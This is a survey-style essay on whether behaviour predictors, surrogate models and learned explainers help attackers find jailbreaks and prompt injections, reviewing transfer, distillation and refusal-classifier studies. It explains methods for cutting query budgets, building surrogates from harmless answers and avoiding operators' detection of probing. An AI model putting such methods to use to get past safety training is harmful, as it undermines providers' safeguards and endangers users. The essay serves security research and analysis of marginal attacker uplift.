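# Behaviour-prediction models as tools for attacking the systems they explain

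## Predictors, explainers and surrogates, and what each one knows about a model

Behaviour-prediction models forecast how another model will respond to an input. Researchers train them because the systems they want to understand are too large to read directly. Some forecast a single outcome, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Others, the learned explainers, forecast how an answer would change if someone edited the question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make such forecasts, for instance that a chatbot would stop misreading a piece of code if someone renamed two parameters in the code.

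People who attack AI systems look for a change to an input that makes a closed system fail, and they often practise on a stand-in model first. A model that predicts which input changes would alter another model's answer may help them find a harmful change, depending on the kind of forecast it makes and whether forecasting replaces a part of the attack that takes time, money or effort.

### Access, attacks and how to count them

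The target model is the system that someone wants to predict, explain or attack. Someone with black-box access can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see inside it. White-box access adds the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model does, and the model's internal activity on each input. For example, a person who uploads pictures to a photo-tagging app and reads the tags has black-box access to the tagger, while an engineer who has the network's files has white-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker also knows the training data and an attacker with partial knowledge is "gray-box".

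Black-box access also varies in how much each answer reveals. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes interfaces that return a probability for every label, those that return scores for the top few, and those that, like the photo app, return only labels. With chat models, access also determines which text a person can change. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a chat model's input into the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, and the model's own replies so far. A customer of a hosted chatbot can normally write only the user's messages, while someone who runs the model on their own computer can rewrite all three.

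An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Changing the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for the eye to notice may make an image tagger return "teapot". *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) describes the attack as a search for the change δ, no larger than a limit Δ, that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and the loss measures how wrong the output is. An attack is targeted if it aims for a specific wrong tag, such as "teapot", and untargeted if any wrong tag will do. Text is harder to attack this way than images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the altered sentence must still mean what the attacker needs.

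The usual attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or safeguards should prevent. For example, if a developer has restricted a cookery assistant to questions about food, a user who finds a wording that gets it to give chess advice has jailbroken it. It is a prompt injection if a user asks for a summary of a recipe page and the summary recommends turnips because the page's author hid a line telling any AI reader to do so. Here the user is the victim rather than the attacker. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, since it also counts a direct kind in which the user types the overriding instructions.

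A judge then decides which attempts worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the judge as a person, a simple text-matching rule or another model that marks each reply 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts marked 1. If a tester sends the cookery assistant 100 questions about chess and the judge finds chess advice in 12 of the replies, the rate is 12%. The rate is only as good as the criterion for success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a rule defining misbehaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted, since a tester who asks each question twenty times and keeps the best reply will tend to report a higher rate than one who asks once.

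The query budget is the number of inputs a searcher can send to the target before cost, limits or detection stop the search. If the cookery app allows 200 messages a day and the searcher has one day, the budget is 200.

### Four kinds of model

Suppose an outsider wants to work out how the cookery assistant will treat messages about chess. Four kinds of model could help, and they differ in their inputs and outputs.

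| Model | What goes in | What comes out | With the cookery assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Any input the target accepts | A full output, in place of the target's | A chess question; a stand-in reply |
| Behaviour predictor | An input | A forecast of one property of the output | A chess question; "82% likely to refuse" |
| Learned explainer | An input, usually the target's output, and a part or proposed edit | A forecast of whether or how the output would change | A refused question and one word in it; "without this word, an answer" |
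| Generator | A goal or a starting input | New candidate inputs | "Get a chess tip"; twenty differently worded messages |

A surrogate stands in for the whole target. Its owner can study it with white-box access and unlimited queries, find inputs that work on it, and then try those inputs on the real target. An input that works on both has transferred. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, link the chance of transfer to how similar the two models' boundaries between answers are. A surrogate is usually trained to imitate the target, but an off-the-shelf model that does the same job can sometimes be used instead.

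A behaviour predictor returns one number about one behaviour, and nothing about the rest of the reply. It is easy to confuse with a judge, which also returns one verdict, but a judge scores an existing reply, while a predictor makes its forecast before the target replies.

Learned explainers predict how a model's output differs between two inputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines this difference exactly. The target model M runs on an input x, then on x with a part s deleted. The distance between the two outputs, d(M(x), M(x without s)), is the target's input sensitivity to s. Li and colleagues train the explainer on many such measurements to predict, without a fresh run of the target, whether deleting s would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

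Karvonen and colleagues also allow counterfactual edits other than deletion, such as rewording. They distinguish two kinds of explanation, free-form accounts of why the target behaved as it did and claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They score only the claims, because anyone with access to the target can test one by making the edit, whereas a persuasive account may be partly wrong in ways that no single test exposes.

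A generator produces inputs. Suya and colleagues describe networks that take an image and return a version altered to fool a classifier. NIST describes a language-model counterpart in which an attacker model writes candidates, a target replies and a judge scores the replies. A generator doesn't need much information about the target, since it could write a thousand messages more or less at random for another component to sort.

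Some of these models can substitute for others. Anyone with a surrogate can use it as a rough predictor, by running it and checking whether the reply is a refusal, and as a rough explainer, by running it on both versions of the input and comparing the replies. Anyone with a predictor can estimate an edit's effect on the one behaviour it predicts by subtracting the forecast for the original input from the forecast for the edited one. Yes-or-no forecasts about edits cannot replace a surrogate, however many there are, because they do not provide the target's actual replies.

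Subtracting one forecast from another can also be unreliable when the inputs are similar. A predictor may separate chess questions from soup questions very well and still be useless for comparing two chess questions that differ by a word, because the error in each forecast can easily exceed the difference being measured. An attacker who alters one input step by step needs that fine comparison, so a good score on varied inputs is weak evidence that a predictor will be useful for search.

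### Cases that blur the lines

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The resulting copy accepts any input and returns a full reply, so it can serve as a surrogate even if its maker did not intend that. NIST, summarising research on extracting models through queries, reports that exact extraction is impossible and that the alternative is a model that differs from the original but performs similarly on the task. Such a copy can match the original on nearly every ordinary message but respond differently when someone deletes a word, so it may be a poor guide to how edits affect the original.

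A model can also answer questions about itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, mark a cue, which is a continuous stretch of the input, and ask the model how the assistant's answer would change without it. Its inputs and outputs make this model an explainer, and it is the same model as its target, or nearly the same. Li and colleagues hold the target fixed and train only the explainer, so by the end the explainer no longer behaves quite like the model it describes. They acknowledge this difference and use "self-explaining" in a loose sense.

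Whether an explainer predicts a model better when it is built from that same model is an empirical question. Privileged access is information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer cannot. The standard test trains the target and an unrelated model on identical data about the target, then compares their predictions. The result matters for security because, if privileged access is small or absent, an outsider who has collected enough of a closed system's replies could train an explainer as good as any built from the system itself. If privileged access is large, only whoever holds the system's weights can build the best explainer.

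The hardest case to place is a general chatbot that has to predict a model's behaviour from one transcript. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a problem cut into segments and one observed run of an AI model on it. Claude then scores each segment from 0 to 1 for how likely its removal would be to change the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues similarly show an outside model a transcript and a proposed edit, and ask for a probability. The chatbot is doing an explainer's job here, but it is not a learned explainer, because nobody has trained it on the target's behaviour. It relies on the transcript and its general knowledge of language models.

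Anyone with a chatbot subscription, including an attacker, can ask the chatbot to guess how a model will behave. Its guesses are therefore a natural baseline for marginal uplift, which is what a released tool adds to what an attacker could already do. An explainer that forecasts no better than the chatbot adds little, except perhaps speed or a lower price, even if its accuracy is high.

### Why search is the costly step

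An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate how to alter a picture using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change to each pixel. A black-box attacker does not have the classifier's gradient, so they have to send a candidate picture, read the answer, revise the picture and try again. Suya and colleagues call this a query-based attack. They distinguish it from a transfer attack, in which the attacker works on a surrogate, and a hybrid attack, which combines the two. NIST says the primary challenge in creating adversarial examples in black-box settings is reducing the number of queries.

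A 50-word message with 20 possible replacements for each word has 1,000 single-word edits and 490,000 two-word edits. Chat models also vary their replies from one run to the next, so one trial may not be enough to show an edit's effect. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt for their evaluation data. Testing every single-word edit that many times would take 30,000 queries. Competent searchers don't try every edit, but any shortcut needs some information about which edits are promising.

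Queries take time and money. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues noted that earlier targeted attacks on a standard image classifier took on the order of millions of queries, and that one commercial image filter charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand after a free allowance, or about $2,400 for a million. Search methods now need far fewer queries, and NIST says that evading a classifier typically takes fewer than 1,000.

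An attacker has to probe a model many times before succeeding. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that this probing is conspicuous because it tends to consist of near-identical inputs in quick succession. They compare it with guessing a password. Just as a login page locks the account and raises an alert after a few failures, a model's operator can respond to suspicious queries by tightening rate limits, blocking access or inspecting the logs. Their examples come from image classifiers, but chatbot operators also keep logs.

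A predictor could save an attacker effort. If one candidate in 1,000 works, an attacker who sends them in random order needs about 1,000 queries on average to find one that does. If a predictor running on the attacker's own computer can pick out a subset in which one in 50 works, the average falls to about 50. A learned explainer might help one step earlier by indicating which parts of an input are worth changing.

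Karvonen and colleagues note that good performance on their forecasting task is not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the target could make the edit and observe the result. An attacker with cheap, unlimited access therefore gains almost nothing from a forecast. Forecasts become more useful as queries become scarcer, and they are most useful to an attacker who gets no feedback, such as someone who plants text on a web page for other people's assistants to read.

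Even then, sorting can only find a success that is already among the candidates, and the forecasts have to be reliable on strange inputs, where searches tend to lead and training data is thin. The predictor's training labels also come from the target. Karvonen and colleagues ran their pipeline on tens of thousands of prompts, sampling each repeatedly, before they tested any edits. An attacker who had to do the same would use up the queries the predictor was supposed to save, but one who downloads a finished predictor would not.

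## Surrogate models and when attacks on them carry over to the target

Training a surrogate uses queries too, but Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) how few an attacker may need. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, whose online service automatically trained and hosted a classifier. The service returned a digit for each image submitted but revealed nothing about the network it had built, so the researchers had only black-box access even though they had supplied the training data.

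They built one surrogate without using any of that data. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, used MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a small network on the labels. Then they made new images in the regions where the small network's output changed fastest, sent those to MetaMind for labels, and trained again. After six rounds they had used 6,400 queries. They then altered 10,000 other digits to fool the surrogate, while keeping them readable to people, and sent them to MetaMind. The classifier misread 78.72% of the altered digits, against about 5% of ordinary ones. With a surrogate that started from 150 digits in a standard collection, it misread 84.24%. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time.

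The two digit surrogates classified only 67% and 81% of ordinary digits correctly. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with transfer, because attacks on the least accurate of three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier transferred about as well as attacks on the others. Their comparison of nine surrogate designs on digits suggests otherwise. Attacks on the most accurate design, which was also a copy of the target's, transferred best, at 76%, while the rate was lowest, at 43% to 54%, for the three least accurate designs, which lacked the kind of layer best suited to images. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a rough guide to whether a surrogate fails where the target fails, which is what an attacker needs.

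The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a far simpler method, could each serve as a surrogate for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

### Why two models make the same mistakes

A small change δ to an input raises the target's loss by roughly δ · g, where g is the target's gradient. An attacker who does not know g has to choose δ using the surrogate's gradient. The more closely the two gradients align, the more the change raises the target's loss. Papernot and colleagues checked this on images of digits by comparing the signs of the two gradients at each pixel. The signs matched far more often than chance, mainly on the central pixels, where the digits are. Surrogates whose attacks transferred less well matched the target on fewer pixels.

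*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers a reason for the agreement. Training images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, but people don't notice them and small changes can erase them. Because these patterns are in the data, two classifiers trained on similar data tend to rely on the same ones, and an input that exploits them fools both. The paper tests this by training several network designs on images that carry the fragile patterns one classifier relies on. The designs that learned most from those images were the most vulnerable to attacks built against that classifier.

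Language models share errors too, at least on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between related models and between more accurate ones. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even independent guesses would have correlated errors. Neither study tested attacks. Their results make it plausible that models from different companies share weaknesses,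 but don't show that the shared weaknesses include those that matter for safety.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked out what two models must have in common for an attack to transfer. They write a model as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w holds the weights that turn the list into an output. A second model could scramble this list and compensate in its final weights. It would compute the same function from a different internal representation, so any change to x would change both models' outputs equally.

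A change δ made directly to the first model's internal list of numbers adds w · δ to that model's output. The same change adds w · Qδ to the second model's output, where Q is the matrix that relates the two representations. The effects match only if Q preserves that product. If Q is a random rotation, the best internal attack on the first model is equally likely to push the second model's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. The average size of the effect that carries over is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the length of the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that is a little over 1%.

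Experiments supported the distinction. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images transferred between classifiers with little loss of effect, while changes to the internal representations mostly failed to transfer. They found the same failure when they attacked language models by replacing words with optimised numbers. A typed jailbreak changes the input, so it can transfer. But real models compute similar functions rather than identical ones, and the proof does not establish how similar they have to be.

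### Where transfer fails for image classifiers

Published success rates for attacks on image classifiers are hard to compare. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found that researchers often tested a new method against older ones designed for attackers with less information, which made the older methods look weaker than they are. When Suya and colleagues gave one of the older methods a surrogate, the newer method no longer outperformed it. Comparisons of transfer attacks also tend to allow each method the same number of steps rather than the same running time, which puts methods with quick steps at a disadvantage.

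The choice of target matters more. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two image classifiers of the same design, one trained normally and one adversarially. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the normally trained classifier, and none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one. The attack that did best against the adversarially trained classifier does not use a surrogate, and its success rate still fell from 79.04% to 16.06%. One of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% under a defence published in 2020.

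Papernot and colleagues had seen the same thing on a small scale. When they trained a digit classifier on images with large enough alterations, only 1.31% of their transferred images still fooled it. Djilani and colleagues allowed alterations about a nineteenth as large per pixel as those in the MetaMind test. When they allowed larger ones, the gap between the two classifiers narrowed.

They then asked whether an attacker could recover some of the loss by using a robust surrogate. The table shows success rates for two of the attacks, GHOST and BASES. The ordinary target is a standard classifier, and the robust target is one of the best-defended classifiers available.

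| Surrogate and target | GHOST | BASES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 49.36% | 81.08% |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 17.95% | 17.94% |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 0.53% | 1.26% |
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 8.16% | 12.55% |

Attacks were less successful when the surrogate was robust and the target was not, or the reverse. Releasing a robust model therefore gives attackers a better surrogate for other robust models, though success rates against those stayed low. One defence that blended a robust model with an ordinary one did worse against black-box attacks than its white-box ranking suggested. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary half was too similar to the attackers' surrogates.

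### Conflicting early results for language models

The best-known evidence of transfer between language models is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023). Zou and colleagues used white-box access to two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to search for strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 such requests and sent the combined prompts to closed models. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

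In those figures, the attacker gets several tries per request. No single string succeeded on more than 47.4% of the requests on GPT-3.5 or 34.5% on GPT-4, though several strings joined together reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5. Without any string, the rates were 1.8% and 8.0%. The choice of Vicuna as a surrogate may also have helped, because its developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. This made it a partial copy of the target on which the strings worked best.

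Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same surrogates and tried the resulting strings on 13 open models. They counted only the increase in harmful replies that a string caused, and they judged replies with a safety model, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched text. Transfer was inconsistent, and it was poorest for models whose developers had used preference training, which rewards replies that people or other models rate more highly. On three of those models, the average increase was zero. Strings found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they warned that OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime.

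Some of these attacks barely worked even on the surrogate used to find them. When Meade and colleagues ran the search directly on the larger Llama 2 model, the resulting strings raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. An attack that barely works on its own surrogate is unlikely to work on another model, so a failed transfer does not by itself show that two models are dissimilar.

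In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used altered images to attack more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. The images always jailbroke the models they were optimised on but almost never jailbroke any others, even when two models shared the same language model or vision component. Optimising an image on eight models at once did not help it transfer to other models.

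Pictures optimised to draw harmful replies from one model transferred only to very similar models. When two models started from identical weights and learned from overlapping data, a picture made for one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect faded as the target continued training. Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer by optimising on eight models very similar to the target, which an outsider attacking a closed model would not normally have.

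Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between image and text attacks to the way many of these models process pictures. A separate component converts the picture into numbers and inserts them among the language model's internal representations, so altering the picture works like altering those representations directly. Text attacks on the same kind of model did transfer, but the same string could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

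### Similarity and strength as separate causes

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict these successes and failures. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 inputs to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They collected ten replies to each input from each model, and GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

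They define an input's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, so a strong jailbreak works nearly every time. Its success is the highest of the ten, so one bad reply is enough for high success. Transfer means that an input with high strength on the source model, which serves as the surrogate, also has high success on the target.

Their measure of similarity uses only harmless text. They gave each model 10,000 ordinary instructions and recorded its internal representation of each one about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others whose representations were closest. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical lists score 1. If the two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours on average, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.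 Two models can score highly even if their internal coordinates differ, as long as they group the same instructions together.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an input's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. They used AUROC, the probability that an input that works on the target ranks above one that fails, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They plotted 380 pairs, counting both directions, but only 190 comparisons are distinct because they averaged the results for the two directions and similarity is the same both ways.

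No pair with high similarity had weak transfer in this sample, so high similarity was a reliable warning. Low similarity did not rule out transfer, particularly for small models, because those pairs varied widely and some transferred well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was much tighter, and transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity. The relationship may look somewhat stronger than it is because the researchers chose the layer that best predicted transfer.

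AUROC measures how well the surrogate ranks inputs, not how many of them succeed on the target. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 inputs work on a well-defended target and the surrogate ranks those ten at the top. The AUROC would be close to 1, even though most inputs that jailbreak the surrogate would fail on the target. An attacker could still use the surrogate as a behaviour predictor to choose which ten to send.

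### Copying a target from its harmless answers

A correlation between similarity and transfer could come from something else that related models share, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity directly. They used distillation to train a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included examples of the source model's own refusals, because further training can erode a model's safety behaviour, but they never asked the target anything harmful. They did this for three pairs of models, with the source and target in each pair coming from different model families.

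Similarity rose in all three pairs. It rose most when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was distilled from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their score went from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours they had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family changed similarity very little, perhaps because such models already share training data or are distilled from one another.

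Distillation also increased transfer. In one test, the researchers kept the original 10,329 inputs and selected those that were strong on the source model. The inputs selected after distillation were more successful on the target, whichever cut-off for strength the researchers used. The target and its replies had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the selection. Training the source model on the target's harmless answers had made it more useful for identifying attacks that would work on the target.

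Part of that gain could arise because training made the source model harder to jailbreak. Fewer inputs would then pass the cut-off, and those that did might work on almost any model. Comparing the source model before and after training cannot separate this effect from the effect of similarity to the particular target. A source model trained on a third model's answers would be a useful control. The gains in transfer also did not closely track the gains in similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer.

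A further test is less open to this objection. The researchers created new jailbreaks with white-box access to the source model, both before and after distillation, and tried both sets on the target. The set made after distillation transferred better for all three pairs, and much better for the larger source models.

If the result holds for closed systems, a provider that watches for harmful requests would miss this kind of preparation, because the attacker's questions are ordinary ones. But the attacker would have to send tens of thousands of them, which is a lot for many attackers. At 200 messages a day, the limit in the earlier cookery app example, sending 52,000 would take 260 days, and a provider's limits on distillation might stop the attacker sooner. An attacker might also settle for copying only the decision to refuse, which is much less to learn.

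Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which they ran without the input and output filters that a hosted chatbot may have. The scores depend on one language model's judgement, though it was a stricter judge than many earlier studies used, chosen because weaker judges tend to count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. The attacks were all single messages. The experiments show that harmless answers can carry information about a model's weaknesses, but they don't show how much an outsider could learn about a closed product this way.

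### Tests on closed models in 2026

Studies from late 2025 and 2026 support the idea that the best surrogates are models closely related to the target. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models fine-tuned from a public one. Simple predictors using the public model's internal representations predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen fine-tuned version, with around 75% accuracy or more for one Llama 2 model. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model therefore gives attackers a very similar model to practise on. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models that accept images with open ones, from the same developer where possible. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones.

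The surrogate's size also seems to affect transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that transfer among open models was asymmetric. Jailbreaks found on smaller or weaker models often failed on the largest one, so the study recommends larger open models as surrogates. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters to make altered images. Requests with these images succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 24% and 30% for the same requests without an altered image. The study attributes this failure to transfer to the difference in size, but limited resources prevented a test with a larger surrogate.

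Text attacks have done better against some closed models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reused them on two closed reasoning models. They succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the same study, the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues succeeded only 2.0% and 2.7% of the time, so their early figures are a poor guide to how well that method works now. The gap between methods on the same two targets also shows that success depends heavily on the attack itself, as Angell and colleagues' separate measure of strength would suggest.

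These rates don't extend to closed models in general. *JailBound* (2026) carried jailbreaks from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to many others. The average success rate was 56.5% on a larger Qwen model and 41.2% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Rates were in the middle of the range for Gemini models and lowest for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was more vulnerable than a Qwen model with 7 billion, so belonging to the surrogate's family did not fully predict vulnerability. The study also suggests that the inputs most finely tuned to the surrogate may transfer worse because they exploit its quirks. Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023, when longer searches sometimes reduced transfer.

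Jailbreaks also become less effective as providers update their models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested a new attack on leading models in May 2026 and, after informing the developers, on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much less effective on the later model, though some attempts still worked. The comparison cannot show whether OpenAI had blocked that attack specifically or made the model more robust in general. If the cause was a general change, an attacker who had trained a surrogate on the older version might have to query the new one to train it again.

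## Models that predict a single outcome, such as refusal or a successful prompt injection

Someone looking for a jailbreak mostly needs to know whether the target will answer or refuse. A model that predicts only this, rather than reproducing whole replies as a surrogate must, can be much smaller than the target. Predicting refusal is not enough to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, because the target can answer without producing anything harmful.

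### Forecasting refusals from the request

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built an early refusal predictor for ChatGPT using only black-box access. They labelled a small set of replies by hand and trained a classifier to recognise refusals with 96% accuracy. They used that classifier to label more replies, then trained a second one to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. The second classifier was correct on 76% of 985 hand-labelled questions. Much of the gap in accuracy arises because only the first classifier could read the reply.

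Recent models can predict their own refusals more accurately than earlier ones. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests that ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

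Most of those forecasts were easy, because the models usually treated all three wordings of a request alike. When a model refused some wordings and answered others, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. A forecaster who knew only which response was more common for such a request would be right two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% on the requests it usually answered and 69% on those it usually refused, so it could barely tell which wording would change its decision. The two Claude models did slightly better, at 75% to 79%. An attacker who keeps rewording a refused request needs to predict which wording will change the model's decision. Confidence ratings were not much help, since GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong forecasts.

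Accuracy can also understate how useful a predictor is for search. Llama forecast refusal too often, which lowered its accuracy. Gondil therefore also calculated d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of actual refusals that a model forecast correctly, F is the share of answered requests that it wrongly expected to be refused, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. This score measures how well the forecasts separate the two groups, regardless of whether the model tends to forecast refusal too often or too rarely. Llama's d′ was 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2. Someone who only wants to rank candidates and send the most promising ones first needs good separation and can ignore that tendency.

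Asking a hosted model whether it would refuse a request saves an outsider no messages, because making the request also takes one message. Gondil did not train an outside model on the same data, so the results do not show that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Gondil also tested only undisguised requests.

### Classifiers built from part of the target

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Targeting Alignment* that safety training leaves a refuse-or-comply classifier in only some of a language model's layers. They found that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart partway through the model and closer together again by the end.

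To extract an approximate copy of this classifier, they kept only the first part of the model and read its internal representation h at the end of the prompt. They then trained a simple formula, p = σ(w · h + b), to predict the full model's decision from h, where w and b are learned numbers and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The training labels were the full model's actual decisions, including its mistakes, so the formula learned to predict refusal rather than harmfulness. The difference matters because Llama 2 refused 208 of the 500 harmless prompts in one test set, and a perfect harm detector would have mispredicted all 208.

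The researchers did this for four open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Granite. They measured each classifier's agreement with the full model using the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of refusals correctly predicted, FP is the number of answers wrongly predicted to be refusals, and FN is the number of refusals missed. The best classifiers scored above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, using only the first 20% of the model's layers.

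Agreement was harder to reach on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers trained on one set of prompts and tested on another, the Gemma classifier needed about half of the model's layers to reach 0.9, compared with about a fifth on familiar prompts. They also jailbroke the full models and tested the classifiers on the successful inputs. The share that also fooled a classifier became consistently high only when the classifier contained at least half of the model. A small classifier could therefore match the model on ordinary prompts but predict its behaviour under attack poorly.

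Noirot Ferrand and colleagues then attacked the classifiers and sent the resulting inputs to the full models. Inputs made on a classifier containing half of Llama 2 succeeded 70% of the time on the whole model, compared with 22% when they ran the same search method directly on the whole model. Attacking the classifier also took less time, about 350 seconds per input rather than 850, and used less than half the memory.

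Llama 2 was the most favourable case. On the same prompts, the direct attack already succeeded 62% of the time on Gemma, 91% on Granite and 94% on Qwen, which left much less room for improvement. The two attacks differ in the goal of the search as well as the size of the model. The direct attack looks for an input that makes one particular opening sentence likely, while the classifier attack accepts any input that the classifier predicts the model will answer. The researchers attribute the higher success rate to this broader goal. If they are right, the classifier helped mainly by turning "does not refuse" into a number that a search could improve step by step.

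Success in these tests means the model did not refuse. The researchers deliberately did not check whether the replies contained harmful information, so a stricter judge would probably give lower success rates.

The method requires white-box access, because only someone with the weights can keep half of a model and discard the rest. That person could already attack the model directly, so the extracted classifier saves them time and memory but does not give them access to a closed system. The models tested are also old by 2026 standards. Llama 2, which gave the most striking result, dates from 2023. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues left open whether a classifier extracted from one model could help attack another.

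In *NeuroStrike*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues used open models as surrogates for five related models that they treated as black boxes, including Google's Gemini models. This raised average attack success on the five models from 3.5% to 63.7%. The result suggests that related models share some of the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which fits the evidence on transfer between whole models.

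### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

A predictor trained on plain requests may fail on disguised ones, so Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained predictors on jailbreaks. They tried 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 known kinds on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used a language model to judge whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed.

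Half of the attempts in the training and test data were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to adjust a model's internal activity while it wrote, which nearly doubled the rate of harmful replies. The probes had therefore detected something that influences the outcome, though only someone with white-box access can make such adjustments.

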